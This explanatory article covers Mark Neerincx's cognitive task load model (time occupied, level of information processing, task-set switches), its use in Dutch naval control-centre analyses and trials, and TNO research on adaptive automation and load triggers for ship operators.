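# Mark Neerincx's cognitive task load model and adaptive support for human operators

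## The three factors of the model, 1996 to 2003

The cognitive task load model describes how much thinking a job demands. Mark Neerincx developed it at TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, for people who monitor machinery from a control room or a ship's bridge. It has three factors: how much of the time the operator is busy, how much reasoning the work needs, and how often the operator must switch between tasks. Designers use the factors to judge a division of work between crew and automation, often before the system exists. Neerincx, who is also a professor at Delft University of Technology, later used the same factors to decide when a machine should take over work from a busy operator.

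Cognitive task load in this sense is a property of the work, not of the operator's state of mind. A rested officer and an exhausted one who stand the same watch face the same load, though they may need very different amounts of effort to handle it. In ergonomics, describing demands separately from strain lets a designer plan tasks in advance for employees who are often still unknown, according to *Mental Versus Physical Workload* in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia.

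Changes in staffing made such planning necessary. In *Cognitive task load analysis*, a chapter in a handbook on the design of cognitive tasks, Neerincx (2003) described employers in defence, transport and process control who were raising safety requirements while cutting staff. They moved work into one central control room, automated more of it, and merged jobs. On a ship's bridge, the navigator might also have to supervise the engines and other technical systems. The Royal Netherlands Navy expected smaller crews on its future ships to handle emergencies and oversee complex automation at the same time. Someone who can do either of two merged jobs on a quiet day may still fail when problems arise in both at once, and the navy wanted to know about such failures before it built the ships.

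### From railway traffic control to a "practical theory"

Neerincx and Griffioen (1996) had studied an earlier form of the problem on land. Their paper, *Cognitive Task Analysis*, examined the jobs of railway traffic controllers, for which the Netherlands Railways already had a task load analysis. In their method, the analyst builds a hierarchical model of the job's tasks, lays the actions out on a time line, assesses the load, and changes the task model if the load is wrong. They looked at four aspects of load: the number of actions in a period, the ratio between actions that need fresh reasoning and actions that follow a known rule, long actions without interruption, and moments of overload. They used the analysis to set a provisional standard for traffic control jobs and identify two risks, momentary overload and underload. *Cognitive Support* describes a related experiment that used a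 simulation of a controller's workplace and an aid for dealing with irregularities such as a broken railway switch.

By 2003, Neerincx had revised the four aspects of 1996. He kept the ratio but expressed it as a percentage, replaced the count of actions with the share of time occupied, and added a count of switches between tasks.

Psychologists already had a well-known account of what happens when people do two things at once, the multiple-resource model of the American psychologist Christopher Wickens. In this model, people have several separate mental capacities, and two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same ones. Wickens sorted the capacities along three dimensions: perceiving and thinking versus responding, seeing versus hearing, and spatial versus verbal material. The model explains, for example, why people divide their attention more easily between something they see and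 something they hear than between two voices.

In his doctoral thesis, *Harmonizing tasks to human knowledge and capacities*, Neerincx (1995) acknowledged that Wickens had summed up a great deal of experimental data on pairs of tasks, but objected that the model left out some of what happens when people combine tasks, including switching. He also gave qualified credit to GOMS, a technique that breaks computer work into goals, elementary operations, methods and rules for choosing between methods. GOMS could be strikingly accurate for routine work. In one case he cites, analysts predicted that a new workstation would make telephone operators 3 percent slower, and an experiment confirmed it. The delay would have cost the company almost $2 million a year. But telephone operators repeat a simple, well-practised task, unlike a crew fighting a fire while the engine fails.

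In 2003 Neerincx concluded that no complete theory of cognition could support a feasible analysis of such work, and that none would arrive soon. He proposed a "practical theory" instead, taking the idea of a theory with deliberately limited scope from the British researcher Thomas Green. It should include accepted features of the mind, such as limited processing capacity. Researchers should validate it in one domain, and it only has to predict performance there. Neerincx drew on Herbert Simon's argument that human behaviour looks complex largely because the surroundings are complex. If Simon is right, an analyst gains more from carefully describing events and tasks on the ship than from refining a model of the operator's mind.

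None of the three factors covers which senses a task uses. Two simultaneous streams of information on one screen count the same as one on the screen and one over the radio, although Wickens's model predicts that the first pair will interfere more. Neerincx left out this distinction so that an analyst could apply the model to a whole crew over a whole emergency.

### The three factors

**Time occupied** is the percentage of the available time that the operator spends on tasks. It is the oldest of the three measures, and with it Neerincx adopted the rule of thumb that people should not be busy more than 70 to 80 percent of the time. That figure comes from a NATO survey of analysis techniques that D. Beevis edited in 1992, not from Neerincx's own experiments.

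**Level of information processing** measures how much reasoning the actions need. Neerincx used a framework by Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who studied operators of industrial plants. At the skill-based level, people act automatically, as a trained typist does. At the rule-based level, they recognise a familiar situation and apply a stored procedure of the form "if this state, then these actions". At the knowledge-based level, they have no ready procedure and must analyse the problem, set a goal, try something, observe the result and revise the plan, which can place a heavy load on working memory. Neerincx's example from 1995 is diagnosing a malfunction that almost never occurs. In the 2003 model, the factor is the percentage of actions that are knowledge-based. This measure is coarse because a period of purely automatic actions and a period of purely rule-based actions both score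 zero.

Load also depends on the operator's training and experience, which complicates the claim that it belongs to the work. As people learn procedures, actions that once needed analysis drop to the rule-based level. The same alarm can therefore be a knowledge-based problem for a newcomer and routine for a veteran. An analyst who scores the actions has to assume a certain level of training, and the percentage holds only for operators who have it.

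**Task-set switches** are changes from one task set to another. Neerincx defined a task set as a goal together with the operator's knowledge and mental resources and the objects in the environment that the task involves. In his example, a ship has an engine shutdown and a fire. Announcing the fire alarm and stopping the ventilation both belong to the task set of fighting the fire. Finding the cause of the shutdown and replacing the cooling circuit belong to another, restoring the engine. An operator who goes from stopping the ventilation to replacing the cooling circuit switches task sets, and must recall different knowledge and find out the state of different equipment.

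Neerincx and his TNO colleague N.J.P. van Besouw published experiments on the three factors in 2001. Neerincx reported in a 2003 chapter that each factor affected both performance and mental effort, and that the effects were large in laboratory and real-world settings. That is a good reason to keep all three in the model. But the chapter gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell from it how many switches have the same effect as a given rise in knowledge-based actions.

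### The load space and its problem regions

Neerincx drew the factors as the three axes of a cube, in which any period of work has a position. Work in four regions of the cube causes problems, and designers should try to arrange the work so that no planned activity falls in them. If they cannot, they should give the operator support suited to the demand. How soon problems arise depends on how long the work lasts, and Neerincx distinguished short periods (under 5 minutes), medium ones (5 to 20 minutes) and long ones (over 20 minutes).

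| Problem region | Time occupied | Level of information processing | Task-set switches | Under 5 minutes | As the period lengthens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underload | Low | Low | Low | No problem | Appears after a certain time |
| Vigilance | High | Low | Low | No problem | Performance can fall after 10 minutes |
| Cognitive lock-up | High | Any | High | Can occur | Can occur |
| Overload | High | High | High | Can occur | Can occur, and earlier load carries over |

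Vigilance problems arise when an operator must watch a process continuously but hardly ever has to act. The work is stressful because it is monotonous yet allows no rest. Neerincx cites the psychologist Mark Scerbo's conclusion that the only workable remedy so far is to let people stop when they get bored. Overload can occur immediately, but if the load stays high, its after-effects reduce the operator's capacity for the next problem.

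Time occupied is not enough to describe task load, as an invented example shows. Anna and Ben each work for ten minutes and are busy for eight, so time occupied is 80 percent for both. That is the top of the accepted range, and a traditional time-line analysis would rate the two jobs as equal. Six of Anna's ten actions are knowledge-based, so her level of information processing is 60 percent, and she switches between task sets five times. One of Ben's ten actions is knowledge-based, so his level is 10 percent, and he never switches. Anna's work lies towards overload and lock-up, and a designer might give one of her tasks to a colleague or supply her with ready procedures. Ben's work lies towards the vigilance region, and ten minutes is long enough for his attention to start slipping. He needs a break or more varied work, since procedures would not help him.

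### Why operators lock up

Cognitive lock-up is the tendency to stay with the current task when another has become more urgent. The best-known case is the crash of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 in 1972. Mioch, Looije and Neerincx (2010), in *Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering*, describe how the pilot broke off the landing because of a warning about the landing gear, put the aircraft on autopilot and started working on the fault. He became so absorbed in it that he missed the signals that the plane was losing height.

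Researchers have disagreed about the cause of lock-up. Neville Moray and Ian Rotenberg described it in 1989, after having people supervise a simulated heating system with four parts. When a second fault appeared before participants had dealt with the first, they took much longer to turn to it than they had to the first. Moray and Rotenberg blamed limited mental capacity. If that were the whole explanation, a harder first task should make lock-up worse. G. Meij tested this in a 2004 dissertation, in which participants watched for fires on a ship and had to decide which of two fires to fight. Making the diagnosis harder had no effect. People were more likely to stay with a task if they had already invested in it or if it needed more time to complete. They noticed the second fire but left it until they had put out the first.

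Mioch and colleagues relied on Meij's result when they ruled out the level of information processing as a cause. That left time pressure and the number of tasks waiting. They built both into a computer simulation of a flight crew, in which every goal has a priority and the simulated pilot changes goals only if another goal's priority exceeds that of the current one by more than a "task switching cost":

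switching cost = starting cost × (time pressure + number of active goals)

Time pressure is the time the current goal requires divided by the time available, and it counts as zero below 0.75. With a starting cost of 1, a pilot who has a single goal and plenty of time has a switching cost of 1. With four active goals and a time pressure of 0.8, the cost is 4.8, and a warning has to be far more urgent before the pilot attends to it. The number of goals has the most influence, because each further goal adds a whole unit, while time pressure can double without adding as much. Mioch and colleagues had taken most of their parameter values from the literature and were still testing them.

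They had also altered two of the factors. In 2003 Neerincx counted the switches an operator makes, while the simulation counts the goals the pilot could switch to. The simulation also replaces the percentage of time the operator is busy, which cannot exceed 100, with the ratio of required to available time, which rises above 1 when there is more work than time. The first change is important because an operator who is locked up hardly switches at all, so counting the switches made would place that operator in the wrong corner of the cube. To study lock-up, the factor has to measure the switches the situation demands.

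In 2011, *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup* reported a test in which 16 pilots flew a realistic simulator under different levels of time pressure and with different numbers of tasks. The researchers timed how long each pilot took to start a new high-priority task. The results suggested that time pressure, the number of tasks and the effort they require make lock-up more likely. This supports the explanation but is not conclusive, because the study had 16 participants and, as the researchers noted, lock-up is rare.

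### What the model leaves open

Neerincx gave no formula for combining the three factors into one figure. Load rises with each factor, so a job that scores higher than another on all three is more demanding. In most comparisons, however, each job will score higher on at least one factor, and the model then provides no way to rank them. For example, it does not establish whether an operator who is busy 85 percent of the time with two switches has a higher load than one who is busy 60 percent of the time with ten. The factors are also not independent, because, as Neerincx observed, difficult reasoning and frequent switching both take time and so increase time occupied. A simple sum would therefore count part of the load twice.

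The general model also does not specify where "high" begins on the cube's axes, apart from the inherited threshold of 70 to 80 percent. Neerincx left the boundaries to be set for each domain through expert judgement and performance tests. A score of 60 percent knowledge-based actions, like Anna's, is therefore high only in relation to other work of the same kind. TNO worked on finding the boundaries for naval control centres, and by the time of its *System Design & Cognitive Task Load* (2009) it had numerical indications of the critical regions there.

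The count of switches is the most fragile of the three measures because it depends on how the analyst divides the work into task sets. Suppose that Anna's five switches were all between two fires in different compartments, which she fought by the same procedure. Neerincx counts one procedure applied to two events as two task sets, because the objects differ, so she switched five times. An analyst who grouped the work by procedure would count no switches, and Anna would move out of the overload region without any change in what she did. Neerincx's rule is sensible because she has to keep track of two compartments. But figures from different studies are comparable only if the analysts divided the work in the same way.

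Neerincx defended this roughness as suited to the model's purpose. He placed the model at a "meso-level", between work schedules that run over days and details of human-computer dialogue that take milliseconds. More detailed models of information processing were hard to apply to complex work in real settings, though he thought better simulation might make them practical. His method was for the early stage of a project, when designers have scenarios and a list of tasks but no working system, and can still easily move a task from one person to another. An analysis at that stage has to find the minutes when somebody will probably have too much to do and identify which kind of demand is responsible.

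## Analysing task allocation in a frigate's control centre, 2000 to 2006

To find those minutes, an analyst needs a timeline of who will do what in an emergency that no crew has yet faced. Neerincx and colleagues published a method for building these timelines in 2000, and in a 2003 chapter he showed how they applied it to the control centre of a new frigate.

### From a list of tasks to a timeline

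The method starts with general descriptions of tasks and events and ends with a minute-by-minute account of one emergency. Neerincx illustrated it with a short circuit that sets fire to a pump in the engine cooling system of a ship sailing to Hamburg.

The analyst first breaks the work down into tasks and observable actions, and records who or what will perform each task and what information each action requires. The analyst then lists the events that can trigger those tasks, whether outside the ship, such as a vessel changing to a collision course, or on board, such as a gas leak or an engine shutdown.

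A scenario then assigns times to specific events, starting from a stated condition of the ship and its crew. On the Hamburg voyage, two operators are on the bridge. The short circuit happens at 21:54, but no sensor detects it. A smoke detector reports the fire at 22:03. At 22:06 an alarm warns that the engine is too hot, and at 22:08 the engine shuts down.

For each type of event, the analyst also writes a **basic action sequence**, a general procedure for dealing with it. For a fire, the sequence is to alert the crew, close the section, plan a route of attack, close the doors, put out the fire and remove the smoke. For a shutdown, it is to find the cause, solve the problem and restart the engine. These procedures contain no details about any particular ship or day.

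Finally, the analyst applies the procedures to the events of one scenario and merges them into a **compound action sequence**, a chart in which time runs down the page and each person or machine has a column. The chart contains no choices or loops, because the analyst can fix an action's place on the timeline only after deciding how everything before it turned out. In the Hamburg chart, the engine shuts down while the operator is still dealing with the fire. The operator has to switch between the two emergencies, and must also work out that they are connected before choosing the right repair.

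The analyst can then calculate the three load factors for each person from the chart by adding up the action times, the knowledge-based actions and the moves between task sets. The chart has no loops, so unless the analyst has written mistakes and second attempts into the scenario, it shows the load on a crew that makes no mistakes.

### The galley fire and the war damage

The Royal Netherlands Navy was developing the Integrated Monitoring and Control System for its new Air Defence and Command Frigate. The crew would use this system from the ship control centre to run the ship's machinery and deal with damage. Neerincx and his colleagues used their method to assess the high-level requirements that the navy had given the developers.

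The analysts began with four functions: keeping the ship able to survive damage, keeping it mobile, supporting its "hotel" services, and supporting its weapons and sensors. They divided these until every item was either a specific function of the control system or a task only a person would do, and grouped the human tasks into jobs for one person each.

The team sketched about 40 scenarios and chose two very different ones for full analysis. In one, a fire breaks out in the galley on a quiet day in harbour, and a small crew has to deal with it and with further complications. In the other, the ship suffers severe damage in wartime with the complete crew on board. For each action, navy experts estimated the shortest and longest time it would take and classified it as skill-based, rule-based or knowledge-based. The researchers drew up a fast and a slow timeline for each scenario. The galley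 fire took about 18 minutes in the fast version and 56 in the slow one, and the war damage took 25 and 72. The slow versions were about three times as long as the fast ones, which is a wide range for an analysis that later counts the seconds between switches.

The planned division of work was acceptable by the traditional measure, time occupied, which ranged from 8 to 70 percent against an accepted limit of 70 to 80 percent. The other two factors were less reassuring. Everyone in the control centre had much knowledge-based work, since the managers had to plan, set priorities and coordinate while the operators diagnosed technical faults. In the fast version of the war-damage scenario, which lasted 25 minutes, one manager switched task sets 22 or 23 times, a rate of 54 an hour.

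The war-damage scenario contained more switches when the actions took longer. Neerincx attributed this to the operational requirements being harder to meet. Presumably a slower crew has more unsolved problems at once and has to switch between them.

The researchers also searched the timelines for short peaks, periods of 5 to 15 minutes in which an operator did almost only knowledge-based work and switched tasks frequently. They found the worst peak in the fast version of the war damage scenario. For five minutes, one operator would have to switch to a new task set every 20 seconds, nearly always for an action that needed fresh reasoning, and would interact with the control system 19 times. Neerincx expected the operator to fall behind. The rest of the crew would then have to wait, because this operator was on the critical path, the chain of actions that determines how soon the crew can finish.

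Time occupied would not have shown this risk, partly because it is an average. Someone who is busy for 70 percent of a 25-minute scenario has seven and a half minutes free, but those minutes may all come before or after the peak. Time occupied also does not measure how hard the work is, as in the comparison of Anna and Ben.

The peak occurs on a timeline built from the experts' shortest estimates. If the operator cannot switch every 20 seconds, the actions will take longer and the timeline will move closer to the slow version. The analysis therefore suggests that the crew could not deal with the damage in 25 minutes under this division of work, even if its members could perform each action in the shortest time when doing nothing else. It does not show how often such a peak would occur, because the team chose both scenarios as critical cases.

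### Recommendations for a project already under way

The navy's requirements included many separate aids, from filters that combine sensor readings to advice on damage control. Neerincx thought each would probably help with its own task. But the requirements lacked an overview of how the aids would work together, and managing them could itself add to the load.

Neerincx recommended a single coherent structure for the user interface, with common rules for how its parts respond to the operator. The interface should let the operator switch quickly between task sets, and perhaps keep track of background tasks so that the operator could return to them. For the operator with the five-minute peak, the order of the screens should closely match the order of the actions. Although the analysis had examined who should do what, these recommendations all concern the interface and do not reassign any specific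 task.

Even these proved hard to apply. Development had already started, and the navy and its developers had fixed the development process, which left little room for new requirements. The researchers had done their analysis at the stage when the method is supposed to be most useful, when there was a specification to assess but no finished system, yet it was too late to have much influence. Neerincx concluded that specialists in human cognition need to contribute throughout an iterative design process.

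Other projects could make more use of such findings. *Cognitive and functional (COLFUN) framework for envisioning and assessing high-demand situations* describes a related approach and two assessments made early in development, one of a traffic control centre and one of a naval ship's bridge. Both helped shape operating procedures, support systems, staffing and training requirements. Neerincx and his colleagues also analysed the future control room of the Westerschelde tunnel, a six-kilometre road tunnel in the Netherlands, and found several bottlenecks. For the European Space Agency, they turned the method into an online handbook for designers of user interfaces on the International Space Station.

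In 2003, most of the people who had applied the method had also helped to develop it, and Neerincx acknowledged that there was little experience of how usable it was for others. This matters in practice because the count of switches depends on how the analyst divides the work.

The frigate study had produced full timelines for only two of some 40 scenarios. *Assessing cognitive load distributions for envisioned task allocations and support functions* (2003) describes a prototype tool that made it easier to explore alternatives. For a given scenario, the analyst enters several crew experience levels, task allocations and sets of support functions. The tool then calculates each crew member's load, including short peaks, and the total time the crew would need. Designers need both results, because a change that relieves one person may overload another or delay the whole crew.

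The accompanying example came from the same navy, which wanted a ship control centre that could be left unstaffed when nothing critical was happening. Someone on the bridge would then have to supervise the machinery as well as navigate, and the analysis compared different combinations of these tasks and different forms of support. The tool speeds up such comparisons but still depends on someone's estimates of how long actions take and how much reasoning they need.

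### Predicted and measured load

Such an analysis is useful only if crews experience the load that the analyst predicts and perform worse when that load enters a problem region. The first condition can hold without the second, since a method might correctly predict 50 switches an hour even if that many did no harm.

Marc Grootjen, who had worked aboard the frigate HMS Tromp before moving to TNO and Delft, studied both matters with Neerincx and others. *Cognitive task load in a naval ship control centre* (Grootjen, Neerincx and Veltman, 2006) describes the work in its subtitle as a step "from identification to prediction".

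TNO's 2009 lecture slides describe two trials. The first took place in a realistic simulator of the control centre of a Multipurpose frigate, an older type of ship. The researchers used the method to design eight scenarios with high or low values of the load factors. Three factors that can each be high or low give eight combinations, so a design of this kind can separate their effects.

The crews' actual load differed in the intended direction. Operators switched task sets 0.14 times a minute when the scenario was designed to require few switches and 0.87 times when it was designed to require many. For managers, the rates were 0.20 and 1.7. The level of information processing differed less, averaging 1.9 and 2.7 for operators and 2.3 and 2.9 for managers. TNO concluded that the method predicted high and low values well.

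The second trial took place at sea. The navy had commissioned its four Air Defence and Command Frigates between 2001 and 2004, and at the end of 2005 it began evaluating their control centres with TNO. *TNO & Royal Netherlands Navy*, an account by Noldus, whose software the researchers used to record the sessions, describes one-week trips on three of the ships. An operator and a manager worked through the scenarios together while cameras filmed them and belts recorded their heart rate and breathing. An eye tracker recorded the operator's blinks and pupil size, and headsets recorded speech so that the researchers could analyse stress in the voice. Afterwards, each participant watched a video of the session and rated the complexity of the work and the effort it took, minute by minute, on a five-point scale.

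TNO had designed three scenarios, which it called "optimal", "typical" and "extreme". The table gives the intended level of each factor, with the measured average in brackets.

| Factor | Optimal | Typical | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time occupied | Medium (48%) | High (84%) | High (79%) |
| Task-set switches per minute | Medium (1.57) | Low (0.78) | High (2.14) |
| Level of information processing | Medium (1.62) | High (2.75) | High (2.93) |

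Each factor followed the intended order, and the differences between scenarios were very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .0001 for all three). This is good evidence that a designer can use the method to produce a particular kind of scenario, such as one with long periods of difficult work and few interruptions. It is weaker evidence that the method can make exact forecasts, such as 54 switches an hour, because TNO compared the measurements with the labels low, medium and high.

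When TNO broke the switch rates down by role, the highest were 0.97 a minute for operators and 1.3 for managers, well below the 2.14 given for the extreme scenario as a whole. The overall figures may therefore be closer to totals for the pair than to averages per person. Even at 1.3 a minute, a manager in the extreme scenario switched 78 times an hour, more than the 54 that had caused concern on paper.

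The average time occupied in the "typical" scenario at sea was 84 percent, whereas nobody in the earlier frigate study had been busy for more than 70 percent of the time. The scenarios were different, so the higher figure does not refute the earlier one, but it does mean that the navy could not treat time occupied as a solved problem on these ships.

The scenario that TNO considered "typical" also falls outside all four of the model's problem regions, so the model predicts no specific problem for it. The scenario has too few switches for overload or lock-up, and too much difficult reasoning for vigilance.

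The measure of the level of information processing had changed by the time of the trials. In the frigate analysis, it was the percentage of actions that experts classified as knowledge-based. In the trials, TNO equated it with complexity, and the averages between 1.6 and 2.9 fit the five-point scale on which participants rated their own work. The factor was supposed to describe only the work, but this measure also reflects the operator's experience of it. Any link between complexity and effort is also harder to interpret, because the same person rated both in the same sitting. If the scale ran from simple to complex, the averages for "high" were only around its midpoint, so the trials did not test work that crews found extremely complex.

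### Load and performance

The evidence that load affects performance is less detailed. Neerincx reported in 2003 that performance fell substantially in the problem regions during a study in a full-scale simulator of a frigate's control centre. This supports the model's central claim under realistic conditions, but he added that the effect held for specific load values, so the result does not mean that any rise in switching or complexity makes a crew perform worse.

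The averages from the two trials show what "high" meant in those scenarios, not the points at which crews begin to fail. A manager's high rate of switching was 1.7 a minute in the simulator and 1.3 at sea, but a designer would need separate evidence that performance drops at either rate before using it as a limit.

The trials at sea also compared "old-fashioned manual", semi-automatic and automatic ways of working. Experts rated the crews' performance, and TNO found that the effect of the mode depended on the scenario (p = .025). A comparison in a single scenario could therefore have given a misleading picture of the value of automation.

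Automation also changed the load. The effects of the automation mode on time occupied (p = .017) and time spent on procedures (p = .025) depended on both the scenario and the person's role. An aid that frees the operator may therefore affect the manager differently, since the manager has other tasks and may have to supervise the result. A designer who changes the level of automation would have to redo the timeline for everyone in the control centre.

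These comparisons rest on few people. The degrees of freedom in TNO's tests, which grow with the number of participants, imply a sample of about 20 if each person worked in one role and one mode. Each mode would then have had only three or four operators and as many managers, so one unusually good or bad crew could have changed the results considerably. The small sample matters less for the much larger differences in load between scenarios, because each crew worked through scenarios at different levels of load.

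## From fixed support to adaptive automation, 2002 to 2010

If a timeline shows that an operator is overloaded, a designer can give some of the work to a colleague, but a lightly crewed ship may have no one to spare on the bridge. In his 2003 chapter, Neerincx therefore also described software that reduces the operator's load. He designed it for a bridge where one operator both navigates and supervises the engines, as part of the European research projects ATOMOS and DISC.

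### Four aids for an engine-room fire

He illustrated the software with the voyage to Hamburg, in which one short circuit leads to a fire, an overheating alarm and an engine shutdown. Four functions would help the operator deal with them.

The **information handler** reduces time occupied. It combines sensor readings into a few emergencies and groups them under headings such as fire and propulsion, so the operator has less to read. It also offers overviews, such as one showing the propulsion and electrical systems together.

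The **emergency scheduler** reduces the demands of switching between task sets. It lists every open emergency with a priority, so the engine shutdown appears beside the fire the operator is already fighting. If an emergency becomes more urgent, a bell on the screen blinks and sounds, which should counter cognitive lock-up. Clicking on an emergency opens its procedure.

The **rule provider** displays that procedure and fills in the details of the case, such as which room is on fire. It reduces the level of information processing because the operator can follow a list instead of working out what to do. The operator and the software both tick off completed steps, in different colours, and the ticks remain when the operator turns to another emergency. Someone who leaves the fire to deal with the engine can return to the right step. Neerincx also credited the rule provider with helping task-set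 switching.

The **diagnosis guide** also reduces the level of information processing. In the scenario, it would suggest that the fire and the engine trouble are related and prompt the operator to confirm or reject this. If the operator confirmed it, the software would revise the procedure for restoring the engine.

Neerincx wanted the time needed to use an aid to be short compared with the task. He also considered software that warns operators when they depart from the correct procedure. Such software can only correct people who already know how to begin, and he doubted that it would suit high task loads.

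The developers built the cheapest and most feasible functions into a demonstrator. They postponed the diagnosis guide because it needed advanced technology and nobody had shown that it worked. The operator would therefore still have to do the hardest reasoning in the scenario, connecting the fire with the shutdown, without help.

Grootjen, Neerincx and Passenier evaluated the support in 2002 with 57 cadets of the Royal Netherlands Navy. According to Neerincx, the support improved performance substantially, especially when task load was high. The researchers also looked for signs that cadets followed incorrect advice automatically or lost track of the situation, and found none.

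The model predicts this larger gain at high load, since an aid that reduces load should help most when load is too high. But Neerincx reported the combined effect of the functions, so the result does not establish that each one reduced the load factor it was meant to reduce. Cadets may also benefit more than experienced officers, who already know many of the procedures that the rule provider supplies.

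### Measuring load during operation

The bridge interface had a button for switching the support on and off. An overloaded operator may neglect it, since pressing it is one more task. In adaptive automation, the software switches the support on and off itself. The American engineer William Rouse proposed an early version in 1988, in which the machine helps only when human performance needs support. The machine should also return the work afterwards, because operators with too little to do can lose track of the situation.

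For the TNO researchers, this meant using the load model while the operator worked as well as during design. In their 2009 lecture slides on system design, they asked whether software could measure the three factors in real time, whether researchers could find the regions where performance and effort become a problem, and whether the software could then adjust the support.

TNO built a prototype called ADIOS (Adaptive Interface for Operational Support) and designed an experiment in Rotterdam in which about 60 participants would handle maritime scenarios involving the bridge and the ship's machinery. In one condition, the system would always give advice. In the other, it would switch between manual work, advice and automatic operation according to the participant's load. The researchers planned to use data from the advice condition to define the critical regions, then apply them in the adaptive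 condition.

Comparing adaptive support with constant advice is a stricter test than comparing it with no support, because participants get help in both conditions. But if everyone works in the advice condition first, as planned, practice alone could make them perform better in the adaptive one. TNO concluded that it could generate critical regions and use them to adapt support, and it named situational awareness and trust as important issues. These conclusions do not establish that operators performed better with adaptive support than with constant advice.

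Grootjen, Neerincx and colleagues (2007), in *Design and user evaluation of an interface prototype*, had also tried out an interface that adapts to cognitive task load. Designing such software requires knowing how load relates to performance, because measuring load alone does not show when to intervene. Neerincx, Kennedie and colleagues (2009) addressed that relation for naval crews in *Modeling the cognitive task load and performance of naval operators*.

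### Two pictures of the surrounding sea

Tjerk de Greef and Henryk Arciszewski of TNO developed adaptive automation for another part of the ship, the command centre. The crew there uses a combat management system, software that represents each detected ship or aircraft as a "track". For each track, the crew must identify the type of craft, decide whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile, assess the threat and, if necessary, use weapons.

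*Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* (2009) describes a design in which the human and the machine assess the situation in parallel, and the system stores their assessments separately. The machine's assessment of a track is therefore always available, even when the officer is responsible for that track. If the officer has marked a ship as neutral and the machine has classified it as suspect, what happens next depends on the level of automation.

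| Level of automation | What the machine does about the disagreement |
|---|---|
| Advice | Shows its assessment if the officer asks for it |
| Consent | Alerts the officer to the difference |
| Veto | Acts on its own assessment and informs the officer, who can intervene |
| System | Acts on its own assessment without involving the officer |

*Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft, 2009) describes a system that can divide a single task by track. For example, it could identify 20 airliners and leave three unidentified boats to the officer. The user sets upper and lower limits on the automation in advance through "working agreements".

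De Greef and Arciszewski distinguished two reasons for the machine to intervene. In "local aiding", it deals with one urgent track that the officer has missed or put off. The trigger is usually a distance, such as the range by which the crew must have identified an approaching aircraft. Local aiding guards against distraction and cognitive lock-up, and it does not require an estimate of the officer's load. In "global aiding", the machine relieves an officer who has too much to do, which requires some measure of load.

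### The search for a trigger

One possibility was to take physiological measurements from the officer. Veltman and Jansen (2006), in *The role of operator state assessment in adaptive automation*, analysed recordings of heart rate, breathing and eye blinks from nine Dutch naval operators during three simulated missions. Heart rate was highest in the third mission, which suggested greater effort, but heart rate variability suggested that some of the operators were making less effort in it. Talking may have distorted the variability measure, because it changes breathing. Veltman and Jansen also combined seven measures into a score for every four seconds, but the score fluctuated widely and had no clear relation to the number of events in the mission.

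They acknowledged that this was not a demanding test, since the workload varied little within or between the missions. They still concluded that the measures were unlikely to be useful for adaptive automation.

Asking the operators was no more reliable. A wrist device prompted them for a rating every 90 seconds, but ratings were missing in 11 of 30 runs, often during a busy period such as an attack, when they would have been most useful to the system.

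De Greef and Arciszewski (2007), in *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, used data from the same trial to examine performance as a trigger for help. The combat management system sent the officer a signal when it had new evidence that conflicted with the officer's picture, and recorded how long the officer took to respond. The researchers calculated the average response time and its standard error from a learning phase. A response slower than the sum of the two would trigger help. For one officer, the average was 32.9 seconds and the standard error 3 seconds, so the threshold was 35.9 seconds.

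In one mission, seven of that officer's 21 responses exceeded the threshold. The 21 signals were spread unevenly over about 25 minutes, with one gap of more than seven minutes. During such a gap, the system has no new information about how the officer is coping. The threshold is also questionable because it uses a standard error, which measures uncertainty about the average and shrinks as data accumulate, while individual responses vary as much as before. Many ordinary delays would therefore count as signs of overload.

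De Greef and Arciszewski recognised that response times were too sparse and could reveal a problem only after it had begun. They turned to Neerincx's model for indicators that the system could read continuously from the surroundings. The system could also extrapolate the courses of ships and aircraft to estimate how many would enter the officer's sector in the next few minutes.

In their 2009 version, the number of tracks represents time occupied, because more tracks mean more information to process. The variety of tracks and tasks represents task-set switches. The researchers expected switching tracks within a task to be easier than switching to a different task, whereas Neerincx's original count gives both the same weight. The number of unknown, suspect and hostile tracks represents the level of information processing.

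The last of these indicators depends on the mission. In 2007, De Greef and Arciszewski classed hostile tracks as rule-based work, less demanding than unknown tracks. By 2009, they counted hostile tracks among the difficult ones, because in operations at the time a ship marked hostile often did not attack and the crew had to judge its intentions.

They then combined these indicators with two performance measures, response time and the number of differences between the officer's picture and the machine's. A growing number of differences may mean that the officer is falling behind.

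### Testing the indicators

De Greef and Arciszewski first tested the indicators with 18 university students on a simplified combat management workstation. The students had to classify and identify every ship and aircraft within 38 nautical miles and defend their ship against any that attacked. The three scenarios contained 9, 19 and 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved in a hostile way. Every 100 seconds, the students rated their workload from one to five. The ratings rose with each scenario, and the differences were statistically significant (p < .001).

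De Greef and Arciszewski concluded that the number of tracks and the number behaving unusually were good indicators of load. The result supports the two indicators together but does not show that both are necessary. The hostile share rose with the total number of tracks, from 11 percent to 37 and then 47 percent, so the total alone would have predicted the same order. Another scenario with 34 harmless tracks could have separated the two effects.

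The experiment also used the number of tracks to vary both time occupied and task-set switches, so these two factors could only rise and fall together. It therefore could not test the vigilance region of Neerincx's cube, where an operator is constantly busy but rarely switches between task sets.

The second experiment involved four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy, all with several years of operational experience. Each worked alone at a realistic workstation with four touch screens, steering the ship and directing a helicopter as well as identifying tracks. Two of the four 20-minute scenarios involved conventional air and surface warfare, and the other two involved smuggling with a possible terrorist attack. De Greef and Arciszewski studied the indicators using only the runs without adaptive automation.

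In the smuggling scenarios, a larger share of the tracks was ambiguous, and performance was worse. More tracks were waiting for a first identification, responses to signals were slower, and there were more signals. Yet the participants did not report a higher workload (p = .31). One remarked that he should have rated his workload five for much of the time, because he had not finished all the work.

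Some of these differences are probably less certain than the tests indicate. Several tests have more than 150 degrees of freedom, far more than eight people would normally provide, which suggests that the analysis treated successive periods from the same person as independent observations. The number of signals is also an imperfect measure of performance. Ambiguous tracks are likely to produce more disagreements between human and machine, so a smuggling scenario may produce more signals even if the officer works just as well.

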